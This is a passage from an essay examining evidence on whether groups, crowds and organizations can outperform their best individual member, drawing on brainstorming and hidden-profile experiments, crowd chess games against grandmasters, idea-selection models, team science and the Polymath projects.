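Diehl and Stroebe also tested whether people were loafing or afraid of criticism. Both had some effect on the number of ideas, but much less than working in a group did. The groups did not make up for having fewer ideas by having better ones. In another of their experiments, when students expected individual assessment, real groups averaged 3 good ideas and nominal groups about 13.

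A brainstorming group may still do better than any one member. The students working alone must have averaged at least 27 ideas each to produce 106 different ones, so four people talking had at most about twice as many ideas as one person. But a manager who wants the most ideas from four employees should ask them to write lists before they meet. Groups can also avoid waiting by typing their ideas at the same time. Stroebe and Diehl reviewed such remedies and concluded that even the most successful only raised people's output to what they would have produced alone.

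### Facts that only one member knows

A group has the most to gain from discussion when each member knows something the others do not. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether people share such knowledge. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

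When every student received all this information, 15 of 18 groups (83 per cent) chose A. For another 38 groups, the researchers divided the facts so that A looked worse to each member than he was. Every member learned all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and each learned a different two. In some of these groups the facts made B look best to everyone, and in the others they led two members to favour B and two to favour C. The members could still have discovered all of A's good points by sharing what they had read, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ. Only 7 of the 38 groups (18 per cent) chose A.

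In the groups where the facts favoured B, discussion raised the share of students who mistakenly preferred B from 61 per cent to 75 per cent. All seven groups that chose A included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

Psychologists call such a case a "hidden profile", because the best option is hidden from each member. Stasser and Titus offered two reasons why groups miss it. People tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and facts that everyone knows have more chances to come up. If each of four members has an independent 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time.

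Later studies have confirmed that the problem is common in such experiments. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 studies. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups tended to talk for longer but spent more of the discussion on what everyone already knew.

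Paying people does not solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) offered money for choosing the best candidate, but their groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Getting people to share more information may not be enough either. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading information about job candidates, then had them read a record of a group discussion that covered all the facts. Most still failed to identify the best candidate, because they judged information that agreed with their first impression more favourably. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a paper on how groups of language models share information, reports that an AI facilitator made human groups share more without improving their final decisions.

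The evidence on disagreement is mixed. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report an experiment in which groups were more likely to find the best option if their members disagreed at the start, even when every member's first choice was wrong. Groups that disagreed discussed the facts more intensively and with less bias. But Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in groups they had split between two worse options, B and C.

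These groups failed to do better than their best member when they easily could have. They did not necessarily do worse, because no member could have identified the best candidate from their own facts except by luck. The failure is just as damaging to Hillis's claim, because hiring people who know different things cannot make a company smarter than its best employee if they mostly discuss what they all already know.

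### Groups that beat their best member

Michaelsen, Watson and Black (1989) got a very different result when they tested university students on their course material, first individually and then in teams. According to the encyclopedia article *Assembly bonus effect*, 215 of 222 teams scored higher than their best member. Unlike most laboratory groups, these teams had worked together for some time and took tests that counted toward their grades.

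Tindale and Larson (1992), in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?*, objected that comparing a team's total score with its best member's exaggerates what the team has done. Suppose one student can answer questions 1 to 7 of a ten-question test and another can answer questions 4 to 10. Each would score 7 alone, and together they can score 10 without answering any question that neither could answer alone. Tindale and Larson argued that researchers should instead measure how often a team answers an individual question with an answer that no member had.

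A high total score does not show that a team reasoned better than its members. But a team that can answer every question on a test is more useful than a person who can answer 70% of them. A hospital has the same advantage over a single doctor. This advantage depends on the team accepting the right person's answer to each question.

Laughlin and colleagues (2006) provided stronger evidence, using puzzles in which the letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. People try to identify all ten letters in as few turns as possible. On each turn, they propose a sum, such as A + B, and receive the answer in letters. They then guess what one letter stands for and learn whether they are right. If the answer to A + B is CD, for example, then C must be 1, because two different digits cannot add up to more than 17.

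Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of people working alone. They also proposed more complicated sums, which can reveal more at once. Pairs did not have this advantage, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

These puzzles suit a group unusually well. Everyone has the same information, and anyone can check a deduction by arithmetic, so a low-ranking member with a correct argument can show that it is correct. One person may also find a step that another has missed, and together they can solve the puzzle more efficiently than any of them would alone. Steiner's original formula has no term for this improvement, so Hackman and Morris (1975) added process gains, the extra performance that people achieve by working together.

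Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) tested whether these gains depend on how complicated the task is. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to satisfy the students' preferences as well as possible. Some pairs of students could not share a room or live next door to each other. The researchers made the task harder by adding students, rooms and restrictions. They first tested 1,200 people individually, then randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups of three.

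On simple versions of the task, the groups were less efficient than the most efficient of an equal number of individuals, meaning that they scored lower for the time they spent. On complex versions, the groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual and about as fast as the fastest individual, but the highest-scoring individuals still found better solutions.

Groups may also be better at solving problems than at setting them. In a 1938 study by Thorndike that AI Impacts lists, groups did better than individuals at completing limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. People solving a crossword together can contribute one word at a time, but making one requires choosing words that all fit together, which is hard to do in conversation. AI Impacts also lists a study by Taylor and Faust (1952) in which groups beat individuals at twenty questions, but groups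 of four did no better than pairs.

Across these experiments, groups gain most when members can recognize a correct answer or check each step towards it. Groups lose most when members must take turns speaking, when the right answer is hard to prove, or when the relevant facts are scattered among the members.

### The collective intelligence factor

Some groups may be better than others at almost everything, as some individuals are. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this tendency as a factor of general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups by giving 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources.

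Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single "collective intelligence factor" accounted for over 40 per cent of the variation in their scores and also predicted how well they would play draughts against a computer. The members' average intelligence and the intelligence of the smartest member predicted this factor only weakly. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and if a few people did not dominate the conversation.

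Riedl and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor, which was predicted better by how the members worked together than by their individual skill. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent check, but it used far more data than the original study.

Critics dispute both the collective intelligence factor and its causes. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from several of the earlier studies and argued that the results did not clearly support a single factor. A few groups that made little effort on any task could make one appear to exist. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three new studies with 312 people and found that the members' individual intelligence explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Their results did not support the idea that sharing the conversation more equally makes a group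 more intelligent.

The dispute matters for choosing a team, but it has little bearing on Hillis's claim, because the collective intelligence factor compares groups with other groups, not with their own best members. The highest-scoring group in a study could still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone.

### From small groups to firms

Most of these experiments tested small groups of students who had just met, had about an hour to work and would never meet again. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck compare this to testing a car with four randomly chosen wheels and stopping after ten metres. They think the experiments systematically underestimate what groups can do.

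Experience working together seems to help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when each member had different clues, because they pooled their information. AI Impacts also lists a 2015 study by McHaney and colleagues in which groups that had worked together before were better at detecting deception than newly formed ones. Watson and colleagues followed student teams through more than 30 hours of work for course grades and found that the results overwhelmingly favoured group decisions.

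A firm can also avoid many process losses by changing how people work. It can give different parts of a job to different people, so that nobody waits to speak. It can record what each person produces, which makes loafing harder to hide. It can tell employees who the expert on each subject is, and require that expert to report before a meeting. Some losses remain, such as the time new programmers take from experienced ones under Brooks's law, but these differ from the losses in laboratory groups of strangers.

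Large organizations vary greatly in how well they keep their members working hard. Latané and colleagues contrasted Soviet collective farms with Israeli kibbutzim, which are also collective. Soviet farm families worked private plots that covered less than 1 per cent of the country's farmland but produced 21 per cent of the value of its farm output. In 1963, cows on kibbutzim gave 21 per cent more milk than other Israeli cows. Neither comparison isolates the effect of effort, since the private plots may have grown more valuable crops and the kibbutzim may have had better equipment. But the kibbutzim suggest that people who share the rewards of their work can still be productive.

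The results from small groups apply most directly to meetings, where firms make many of their most important decisions. A board of directors is about the size of the larger groups in these experiments. Its members often have different information, must take turns to speak and cannot prove that a strategy is right. They may know each other well, which helps, but they also know who can dismiss whom. Just as an airman would not accept the right answer from a gunner, a chief executive may not accept it from a junior engineer, however many other engineers the company employs.

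## One grandmaster against thousands of players

Chess players can come much closer than a board of directors to proving that they made the best choice, because they record every move and computers can check it later. Chess has also produced direct contests between one exceptional player and thousands of ordinary ones.

The most famous of these contests is the 1999 chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat an internet crowd. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, the AI safety educator Robert Miles uses it to argue against the idea that corporations are superintelligent. He argues that a corporation could play a strategy game such as StarCraft about as well as the best humans, by hiring them, but not much better. He says a team of fairly good players sharing control of one army would lose to one very good player, and calls the Kasparov game "the classic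 example". Arbital uses the game in a similar way. However, other crowds have beaten grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess.

Crowds did badly at first. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, a former undisputed world champion, beat a team of internet voters in just over 30 moves. According to *The World*, a list of crowd games on the website Chessgames.com, the team ranged from beginners to grandmasters. It did not play as well as its strongest members.

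### Kasparov against the World

Microsoft hosted Kasparov's game on its MSN Gaming Zone website from 21 June to 22 October 1999. Kasparov moved every other day. His opponents, known as the World, had 18 hours to vote on each reply and played the move with the most votes, even if it had no majority. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part.

Microsoft appointed four coaches aged between 14 and 19 to help the voters: Etienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz. Each recommended a move, but voters could also propose their own, according to Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999). Marko and Haworth, who had both played for the World, reported in *The Kasparov-World Match* (1999) that about 5,000 people usually voted and that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest gathered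 on an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts.

Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, connected this small group with everyone else. She collected ideas from the bulletin board, wrote to stronger players and published an analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and the best replies to them. The tree kept analysts from repeating each other's work and showed casual voters why a move was good. The World played her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

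The best ideas came from several people. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) recounts that Krush found the 10th move, a queen move that nobody had played before in that position, on an old pocket chess set. Kasparov called it "an important contribution to chess". The 18th came from Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won the international chess federation's world championship while the game was under way. A bulletin-board user known as Yasha first suggested the 26th, and the grandmaster Ron Henley spent a night checking it. The other three coaches all recommended something else, and Krush's choice won by 42.61 per cent to 42.14, which would be a margin of about two dozen people in a vote of 5,000.

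Kasparov said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other. Michael Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* (2007) that Kasparov often could not tell who was winning. He consulted other strong players and chess programs. He also read the World's public discussions, so he knew much of what his opponents were thinking.

### The disputed votes and the losing move

After 50 moves, each side had only a king, a queen and one or two pawns. Computer databases that list the result of perfect play for every position with so few pieces have since shown that the game should have been a draw.

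On move 51, Krush's recommendation lost a vote for the first time in about 40 moves, by 34 per cent to 39. Someone calling himself Jose Unodos claimed to have rigged the vote, but Microsoft said that was impossible. Two moves later, another participant, Martin Sims, tested the claim by voting repeatedly for a move that gave away the World's queen. He alone supplied about 5 per cent of the vote, roughly the margin by which Krush's recommendation had lost.

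On move 58, Krush's recommendation reached voters too late. Slashdot's *Chess Dispute* quotes a Microsoft spokesman who said that her email, sent at 12:20 pm Pacific time, arrived after 4 pm, when the company usually had nobody available to update the site. Voters chose, by 49 per cent to 44, a move that players on the bulletin board knew would lose. On the next move, angry voters chose to give away their queen, which Salon's *Microsoft chess* (1999) called "chess suicide". Microsoft threw out that result because of ballot stuffing. Three moves later, 51 per cent of voters chose to resign.

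According to the databases, the World's choices on moves 51 and 52 made a draw harder to achieve but still possible, and by move 58 both main options were losing. This suggests a different cause from the one given in *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (Crowther, 2025), which attributes the defeat to voters who ignored the best advice at a key moment.

The World lost the game on move 54, when it sacrificed a pawn on Krush's recommendation. Bacrot had suggested one queen move, and Felecan and Pähtz had suggested another. Either move would have kept the game drawn.

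The voters' trust in Krush had helped the World play excellent moves that the other three coaches did not recommend. On move 54, the same trust led it into a mistake that all three had avoided. When thousands of people follow one adviser, their numbers do little to protect them from her errors.

### How a crowd could outplay its advisers

Nielsen argues that good coordination made the World stronger than any of its members. Kasparov suspected he was playing a group of strong grandmasters who used Krush's name. Krush answered that, in some respects, "Irina Krush" was a pseudonym for the bulletin board.

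One commenter on Nielsen's essay, a tournament player named Steven, doubted that the crowd itself had contributed much. He thought the World played well because it followed Krush and Khalifman. The slow pace also helped the World. Kasparov could calculate in his head better than almost anyone, but this mattered less when his opponents had a day to move pieces around a real board and look up similar games.

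Steven also explained why thousands of weak voters did not ruin the World's play. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and half of 5,000 voters choose at random. Each move gets about 83 of their votes. If the other 2,500 voters split evenly between two moves that the coaches recommend, each of those moves gets 1,250 more votes and easily beats the rest. The World could therefore survive a turn on which, Nielsen reports, 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves.

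This makes a crowd about as good as its advisers. To do better, its members have to improve the advice, which in chess they can do by catching mistakes. Moves have to be played in order, but people can divide up the analysis of a single position. Suppose a player makes a losing mistake on 2 per cent of moves. The chance of getting through 50 moves without one is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent. If other people catch three-quarters of these mistakes before the vote, the rate falls to 0.5 per cent and the chance rises to 78 per cent.

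Extra people are much less useful for looking further ahead. With 30 possible moves at each turn, every additional turn multiplies the number of positions by 30. If analysts examined every possibility, 900 of them could look only two turns further than one person in the same time. Strong players look further by ignoring most moves, but deciding which to ignore takes skill that a crowd of beginners lacks.

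Kasparov's victory fits Miles's claim that a team will struggle to outplay the best human. But Kasparov was not a member of the World, so his victory doesn't show whether the World was better than its best member. The World may still have played better than Khalifman would have alone. Nielsen's claim is also untested, since nobody asked Khalifman to play Kasparov under the same conditions.

### The teams that won

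The most successful crowds came from Chessgames.com, whose members began a series of games against invited grandmasters in 2006. In *Correspondence Chess*, Sandler (2011), one of the players, describes the first six games in an account written with help from his teammates.

The members' first opponent was Arno Nickel, a grandmaster of correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move. The website chose him partly because he had beaten Hydra, an extremely strong chess computer. The website's co-founder expected the members to lose, but they won in January 2007. That July they beat Yury Shulman, who became US champion the following year, and in August 2008 they beat Gert Jan Timmerman, a former correspondence world champion. They then drew a rematch with Nickel and games with Mikhail Umansky, another former correspondence world champion, and Natalia Pogonina, one of the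 world's leading women players.

The team still chose each move by plurality vote, and each side usually had two or three days per turn. Before voting, members divided up the possible lines of play in private forums. Those with powerful computers ran chess engines (programs that search for the best move) for those without. One member, RandomVisitor, regularly supplied analysis from high-end equipment. Another built a website where anyone could add moves and comments to a shared analysis tree. The work was so demanding that one member worried about its effect on the serious contributors' marriages.

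Both sides used engines, but Sandler denies that either simply copied them. In the first Nickel game, members thought of the decisive pawn move themselves and then checked it thoroughly by computer. Against Shulman, they played a strong pawn move that was not among their engines' top ten choices. Nickel judged that the team had played his first game at a rating of 2,700 to 2,800 on the correspondence scale, about 200 points above his own play. That rating measures the members and their engines together. By the Umansky game, one member complained of "doing less and less thinking on our own".

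Planning remained difficult even for this team. Sandler describes the opening as the team's weakness, possibly because people voted for their favourite first moves and then left when the game went another way. On the tenth move against Pogonina, two options received 164 votes each, and the website's software picked one at random. Many of the leading analysts preferred the other and thought the random choice had cost the team its advantage. Some decisions also drew few voters. The team had more than 5,000 members, but the two leading moves in this vote received only 328 votes between them.

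The Chessgames.com list includes four later games by the site's own teams, which drew one game and won another against Varuzhan Akobian, and beat Simon Williams and Arkadij Naiditsch. Altogether, the site's teams won six games, drew four and lost none. Other crowds on the list won three, drew five and lost eight. Pogonina beat one of those other crowds in 2009, a year before her draw with the Chessgames.com team.

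The contrast is striking, but the other crowds often had harder opponents, losing to Karpov, Kasparov and, twice, Magnus Carlsen. The list is incomplete, since visitors to the page mentioned another website that had run similar games for years with mixed results.

### Carlsen against the World

The largest crowd game took place on Chess.com from 4 April to 20 May 2025. More than 143,000 people signed up to play Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, and held him to a draw after 32 moves. Five coaches advised the crowd. The game used Freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, so neither side could rely on memorized openings.

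The crowd nearly lost on its fifth move. TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that 35 per cent of voters chose a blunder that would have given away a piece. A sound move beat it by only 700 votes.

This near miss shows when a plurality vote is dangerous. Random mistakes are spread across many moves, but many people make the same tempting mistake, while the others may split among several good moves. If 35 per cent choose a blunder and the rest split 25, 22 and 18 per cent among three sound moves, the blunder wins even though 65 per cent of voters avoided it. Condorcet's theorem does not help, because it assumes independent errors, and here many voters are misled in the same way.

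Carlsen said that after the opening the crowd "didn't give me a single chance". Luck may have helped the World. On move 12, it made a pawn move that demoralized its own team, according to the coach Dane Mattson. Carlsen was pleased to see the move and only later realized it was good. Mattson said the players then organized their discussions better and began looking for moves that could lose them the game.

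Players cast 508,000 votes, about 16,000 a move, so only about one in nine registered players voted on a typical move. A draw against Carlsen was not typical of recent crowd games. Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, had beaten about 70,000 Chess.com players in the game that previously held the record for size.

### What the record supports

The three best-documented crowds all used plurality voting but differed in several other ways, so the voting rule alone cannot explain their different results.

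| | Kasparov, 1999 | Chessgames.com, first six games | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Four coaches; Krush linked voters to a public bulletin board | Private forums; members shared out the analysis | Five coaches and a forum |
| Pace | 18 hours to vote | Usually two or three days for each side's turn | About a day and a half for a move by each side |
| Engines | Both sides, though the programs of the time handled the ending badly | Both sides, increasingly | Not mentioned in the two reports |
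| Opponent | World champion | Strong grandmasters, including two former correspondence champions | World's top-rated player |
| Result | Loss | Three wins, three draws | Draw |

A crowd that votes without much organization plays worse than its own experts. Karpov's easy win is only one game, but the later votes support this. In 1999, moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes attracted up to 10 per cent of the vote, and Carlsen's opponents almost gave away a piece despite having five coaches.

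Organized analysis can do much better when people have enough time for it. The Chessgames.com teams beat very strong individuals who also had engines and days to think. Sandler reports that the faster pace Pogonina asked for, one day a turn, undermined the team's ability to organize itself. The players in Miles's StarCraft example would have only seconds to discuss each decision, so their likely defeat is weak evidence about an organization that can take a week.

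None of these results measures how much strength a crowd adds. In the Elo rating system, which chess players use to compare their strength, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Steven put Khalifman about 150 points below Kasparov, which gives an expected score of 0.30. Such a player might win 10 per cent of games, draw 40 per cent and lose 50 per cent. Even if the crowd added nothing to Khalifman's strength, it would avoid defeat half the time. If it made him Kasparov's equal, it would still often lose.

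The Chessgames.com teams scored 8 points out of 10, which implies that they were about 240 rating points stronger than their opponents. But ten games are too few for a precise estimate, and the statistical uncertainty runs from roughly 100 rating points to more than 500. Part of any advantage may also have come from better computers or from opponents underestimating the crowd. Nickel said he had "just tried to play interesting chess" in his first game and changed his approach for the rematch.

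A proper test would have the crowd's strongest member play the same opponents alone, with the same engines and time. Researchers would need about 25 games by the crowd to have a good chance of detecting an improvement in expected score from 0.30 to 0.50. Playing them one after another at the pace of Kasparov's game would take more than eight years.

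## Original insight and the best mind in the organization

Members of chess crowds could check each other's analysis, but somebody still had to think of each good move. Critics of Hillis's claim argue that organizations are not superhuman at coming up with ideas, because a group cannot have an idea that none of its members could have had. If they are right, no corporation or state has quality superintelligence, however much work it completes.

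### The best-member ceiling

The argument concerns serial insight, an idea or strategy that someone reaches through one connected line of thought and that people cannot divide among themselves. A company can assign an aircraft's wing and engine to different teams, but it cannot have two employees each come up with half of a brilliant strategy. On this view, the most it can do is find its best strategist and follow that person's advice.

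Arbital describes a hypothetical company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010, when the best programs still lost to professionals. The company could have found the strongest player on its staff, but it probably would not have played far above that person's level, so the world champion would have won. Arbital argues that corporate strategy resembles Go more than it resembles aircraft design. It claims that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive. Robert Miles similarly argues that when a company outsmarts its competitors, it is usually because a few of its decision-makers are unusually clever.

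Both judgments are plausible, but neither comes with data. Chess gives some reason to doubt the Go example, since well-organized teams with days for each move beat grandmasters, although the teams also had help from computers.

AISafety.info supports the ceiling with its example of ten thousand average physicists failing to discover general relativity, because Einstein was thinking "on a qualitatively higher level". But the example compares a group with someone outside it. If Einstein had been a member, the group would presumably have found the theory when he did, and the question would be whether his colleagues made any difference. The real Einstein had help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician who introduced him to the curved geometry that the theory needs and published an early version with him in 1913.

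### Keeping the best of many ideas

Although people cannot divide the work of having an insight, each of them can try to have one. In Miles's simple model of this, each person suggests one idea and the team adopts the best. The quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of them fall between 80 and 120.

The expected quality of the team's idea is

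100 + 20 × *m*

where *m* is the average highest value in *n* draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so the best idea averages about 111, 150 and 165 respectively.

Miles estimated the results by simulation and got lower figures: 107 for two people, about 125 for 100 and about 135 for 1,000. The corrected transcript of his video has the same numbers as the automatic one, so they are not transcription errors. They would fit a standard deviation of 10 to 12 instead of the 20 he stated. His main conclusion still holds, because with a standard deviation of 20 the first hundred people raise the average by 50 points and the next nine hundred by only 15. Even seven billion people, a case Miles left to his viewers, would produce a best idea of only about 228.

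The ceiling holds in the model in one sense, since every idea the team adopts came from a single member. But different members have the best idea on different occasions. In a team of 100 equals, each member's ideas average 100 while the ideas the team adopts average 150, so over a series of problems the team does far better than any member would alone. A team of 1,000 finds an idea better than 152 on 99 per cent of problems, which one person would manage on about one problem in 220. Much of the team's advantage is that it produces more ideas in the same time, because a person who had time for 1,000 attempts at each problem could do as well if one person's ideas vary as much as different people's do.

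The best idea from ten thousand average physicists would score about 177. If Einstein's ideas averaged 200, he would usually beat them, and it would take roughly two million physicists to match him. Nobody knows how far ahead he really was, but ten thousand physicists could fail to match him even if his thinking differed from theirs only in degree.

### Ideas that look like mistakes

Miles pointed out that his model overestimates organizations, because people with the same training tend to have similar ideas and a team may fail to choose the best one.

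If the quality of colleagues' ideas has a correlation of 0.5, the gain from extra people falls by 29 per cent. If managers also misjudge each idea by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20, as large as the spread of one person's ideas, the remaining gain falls by a further 42 per cent.

| People | Independent ideas, perfect choice | Correlated ideas, perfect choice | Correlated ideas, imperfect choice |
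|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 105 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 113 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 126 |

*Average quality of the idea the team adopts.*

With both handicaps, a thousand people do worse than ten people who think independently and always recognize the best idea.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones. If managers mistake every idea above 150 for a blunder, a team of 1,000 will, on average, reject its six best ideas, and hiring more people will not get it past 150. Miles therefore thinks that an organization's creativity and strategy are limited by its decision-makers' ability to recognize a good idea.

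His example is a move by AlphaGo, a Go program built by the AI company DeepMind, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game looked so strange that a professional commentator thought it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. DeepMind said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 strong players each had an independent chance of that size of suggesting it, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would. The others would then probably reject the move, because they had learned that such moves are bad.

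Organizations can sometimes avoid this problem by testing an idea instead of judging it. Anyone can see whether a rocket explodes. But as Miles notes, this test is expensive, and spotting the fault in the blueprints takes much the same skill as designing a working rocket. Corporate strategies are even harder to test, because a company can rarely try a second one under the same conditions.

Adding people may even do harm if nobody can show which answer is right. *The more the merrier?*, a study of groups whose members work separately, found that large groups might not be better than small ones on complex problems of this kind.

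### Hong and Page's problem solvers

Miles's model also leaves out team members building on each other's ideas, which could help organizations. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated this with simple programs that searched for the highest of 2,000 random values, between 0 and 100, arranged in a circle. Each program had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moved forward whenever one of its steps led to a higher value and stopped when none did. The next program then started from that point, and the group finished when none of them could improve the result.

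In one run of Hong and Page's simulation, the best solver averaged 87.3 alone. The ten best solvers averaged 93.2 as a group, but ten solvers chosen at random averaged 94.7. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability" and proved a theorem giving conditions under which a random group beats a group of the best solvers.

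The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both results in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found an error in the theorem and argued that the corrected version does little more than restate its assumptions. Those assumptions imply that all the solvers together always find the best answer, that no single solver always does, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing.

Thompson illustrated the theorem with six solvers, one for each face of a die, and each throw picks a solver. A random group of fifty will almost certainly include all six, and a group with all six always succeeds. In 10,000 throws, the best solver will come up more than fifty times, so the best fifty are all copies of that solver, and they sometimes fail. No employer chooses between groups like these, since ten people painting a house would divide the work, while ten copies of one program would all paint the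 same wall.

She also reproduced the simulation and then tested groups with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median random group, so diversity alone cannot explain the random groups' success.

Later work mostly supports her caution. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, changed the assumptions to ones he considers more realistic and proved that ability then matters more than diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and found that they cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability. On difficult technical or mathematical problems, ability tends to matter more, according to research cited in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*

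The more important result for Hillis's claim is that both groups beat the best individual by about six points or more. Romaniega gives a small example of how this can happen. Four solutions, *a* to *d*, run from worst to best. One solver can only improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, and another can only improve *b* to *c*. Starting from *a*, the first solver alone stops at *b*, and the second alone cannot move. If they take turns, they get from *a* to *b*, then *c*, then *d*.

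The best-member ceiling is therefore not logically necessary, since people who hand over unfinished work can reach a solution that none of them would have reached alone. But each handover in the example produces a visible improvement, whereas some insights require a person to pursue an idea that looks worse for a long time before it looks better.

### Team size and discovery

Scientific papers offer evidence on real discoveries. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) compared teams with solo authors in 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million American patents. The average team paper in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as the average solo paper in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s, solo authors were more likely than teams to write the most cited papers, but by the end of the period a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive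 at least 1,000 citations.

Science papers had 3.5 authors on average by 2000, so the same people writing separately might have collected more citations in total. The result for the most cited papers is more impressive, because three or four people working separately would have only three or four times one person's chance of writing such a paper. The best teams may therefore do more than combine separate attempts. But scientists with promising ideas also attract collaborators and money, which would make teams look better than they are.

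Patents show a similar pattern. *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), by Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming, covers more than half a million inventions. Inventors working alone were less likely than teams to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce an invention of very little value. Singh and Fleming attributed part of the difference to teams' wider range of technical experience.

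A highly cited paper may still contain little original insight. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) therefore tried to measure whether work changes the direction of a field, using 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. Their disruption index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its sources, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only the sources. If 70 later papers cite only the new paper, 30 cite it with a source and 100 cite only a source, *D* is 40/200, or 0.2. A high score suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a negative score suggests that it developed that work.

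*Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarizes findings by Wu and colleagues that teams of three or fewer more often introduced new ideas and drew on older, less popular work. Large teams often took up and developed what small teams had discovered.

Huang and Xie (2026) dispute this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, arguing that it comes largely from how the index works. Large teams cite more sources, so a later paper that cites their work is more likely to cite one of those sources too, which lowers the score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted sources from large teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, the trend reversed. Larger teams were also more disruptive on a new measure they proposed, which compares a paper with one source at a time and averages the results. Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average,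 compared with 2.22 for papers matched by field and decade.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that almost every paper counts as disruptive under the new measure. Wu had also led the original study. In their sample of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had a negative score on the old index, and 106 of these had a positive score on the new measure. This is because an obscure source can hardly ever lower the score. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its sources has 100, at most 100 later papers can cite both, so the score for that source is at least 0.8.

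Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and still found that teams were more likely than solo authors to produce strongly developmental work. This does not settle the dispute, because a large team could produce more of both developmental and disruptive work, and Lin and colleagues did not report whether solo authors were still more likely to produce highly disruptive papers in this comparison.

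Author lists also cannot show who had the central idea. On a paper by six people, one person may have had the idea and the other five may have run the experiments.

### Polymath

Mathematicians have tried to share the work of thinking up a proof. In early 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which guarantees certain patterns in large, many-dimensional grids. He asked them to post small, half-formed ideas instead of working alone. Gowers and Nielsen reported in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (2009) that over 37 days, 27 people contributed about 800 substantive comments and solved the main problem. The participants published the proof under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

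This is good evidence against the idea that insight always needs one uninterrupted line of thought. But mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, and the contributors included Gowers and Terence Tao, who had both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Nobody can tell whether either would have found the proof alone, or how long it would have taken.

A later Polymath project shows more clearly who did what. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by no more than 70 million, the first proof of any such limit. Within months, a Polymath group improved his methods and reduced the number to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then reduced it to 600 with a different method, and a second group, which he joined, used that method to reach 246. The groups probably improved the result far faster than one person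 would have, but the two most important new ideas came from individuals.

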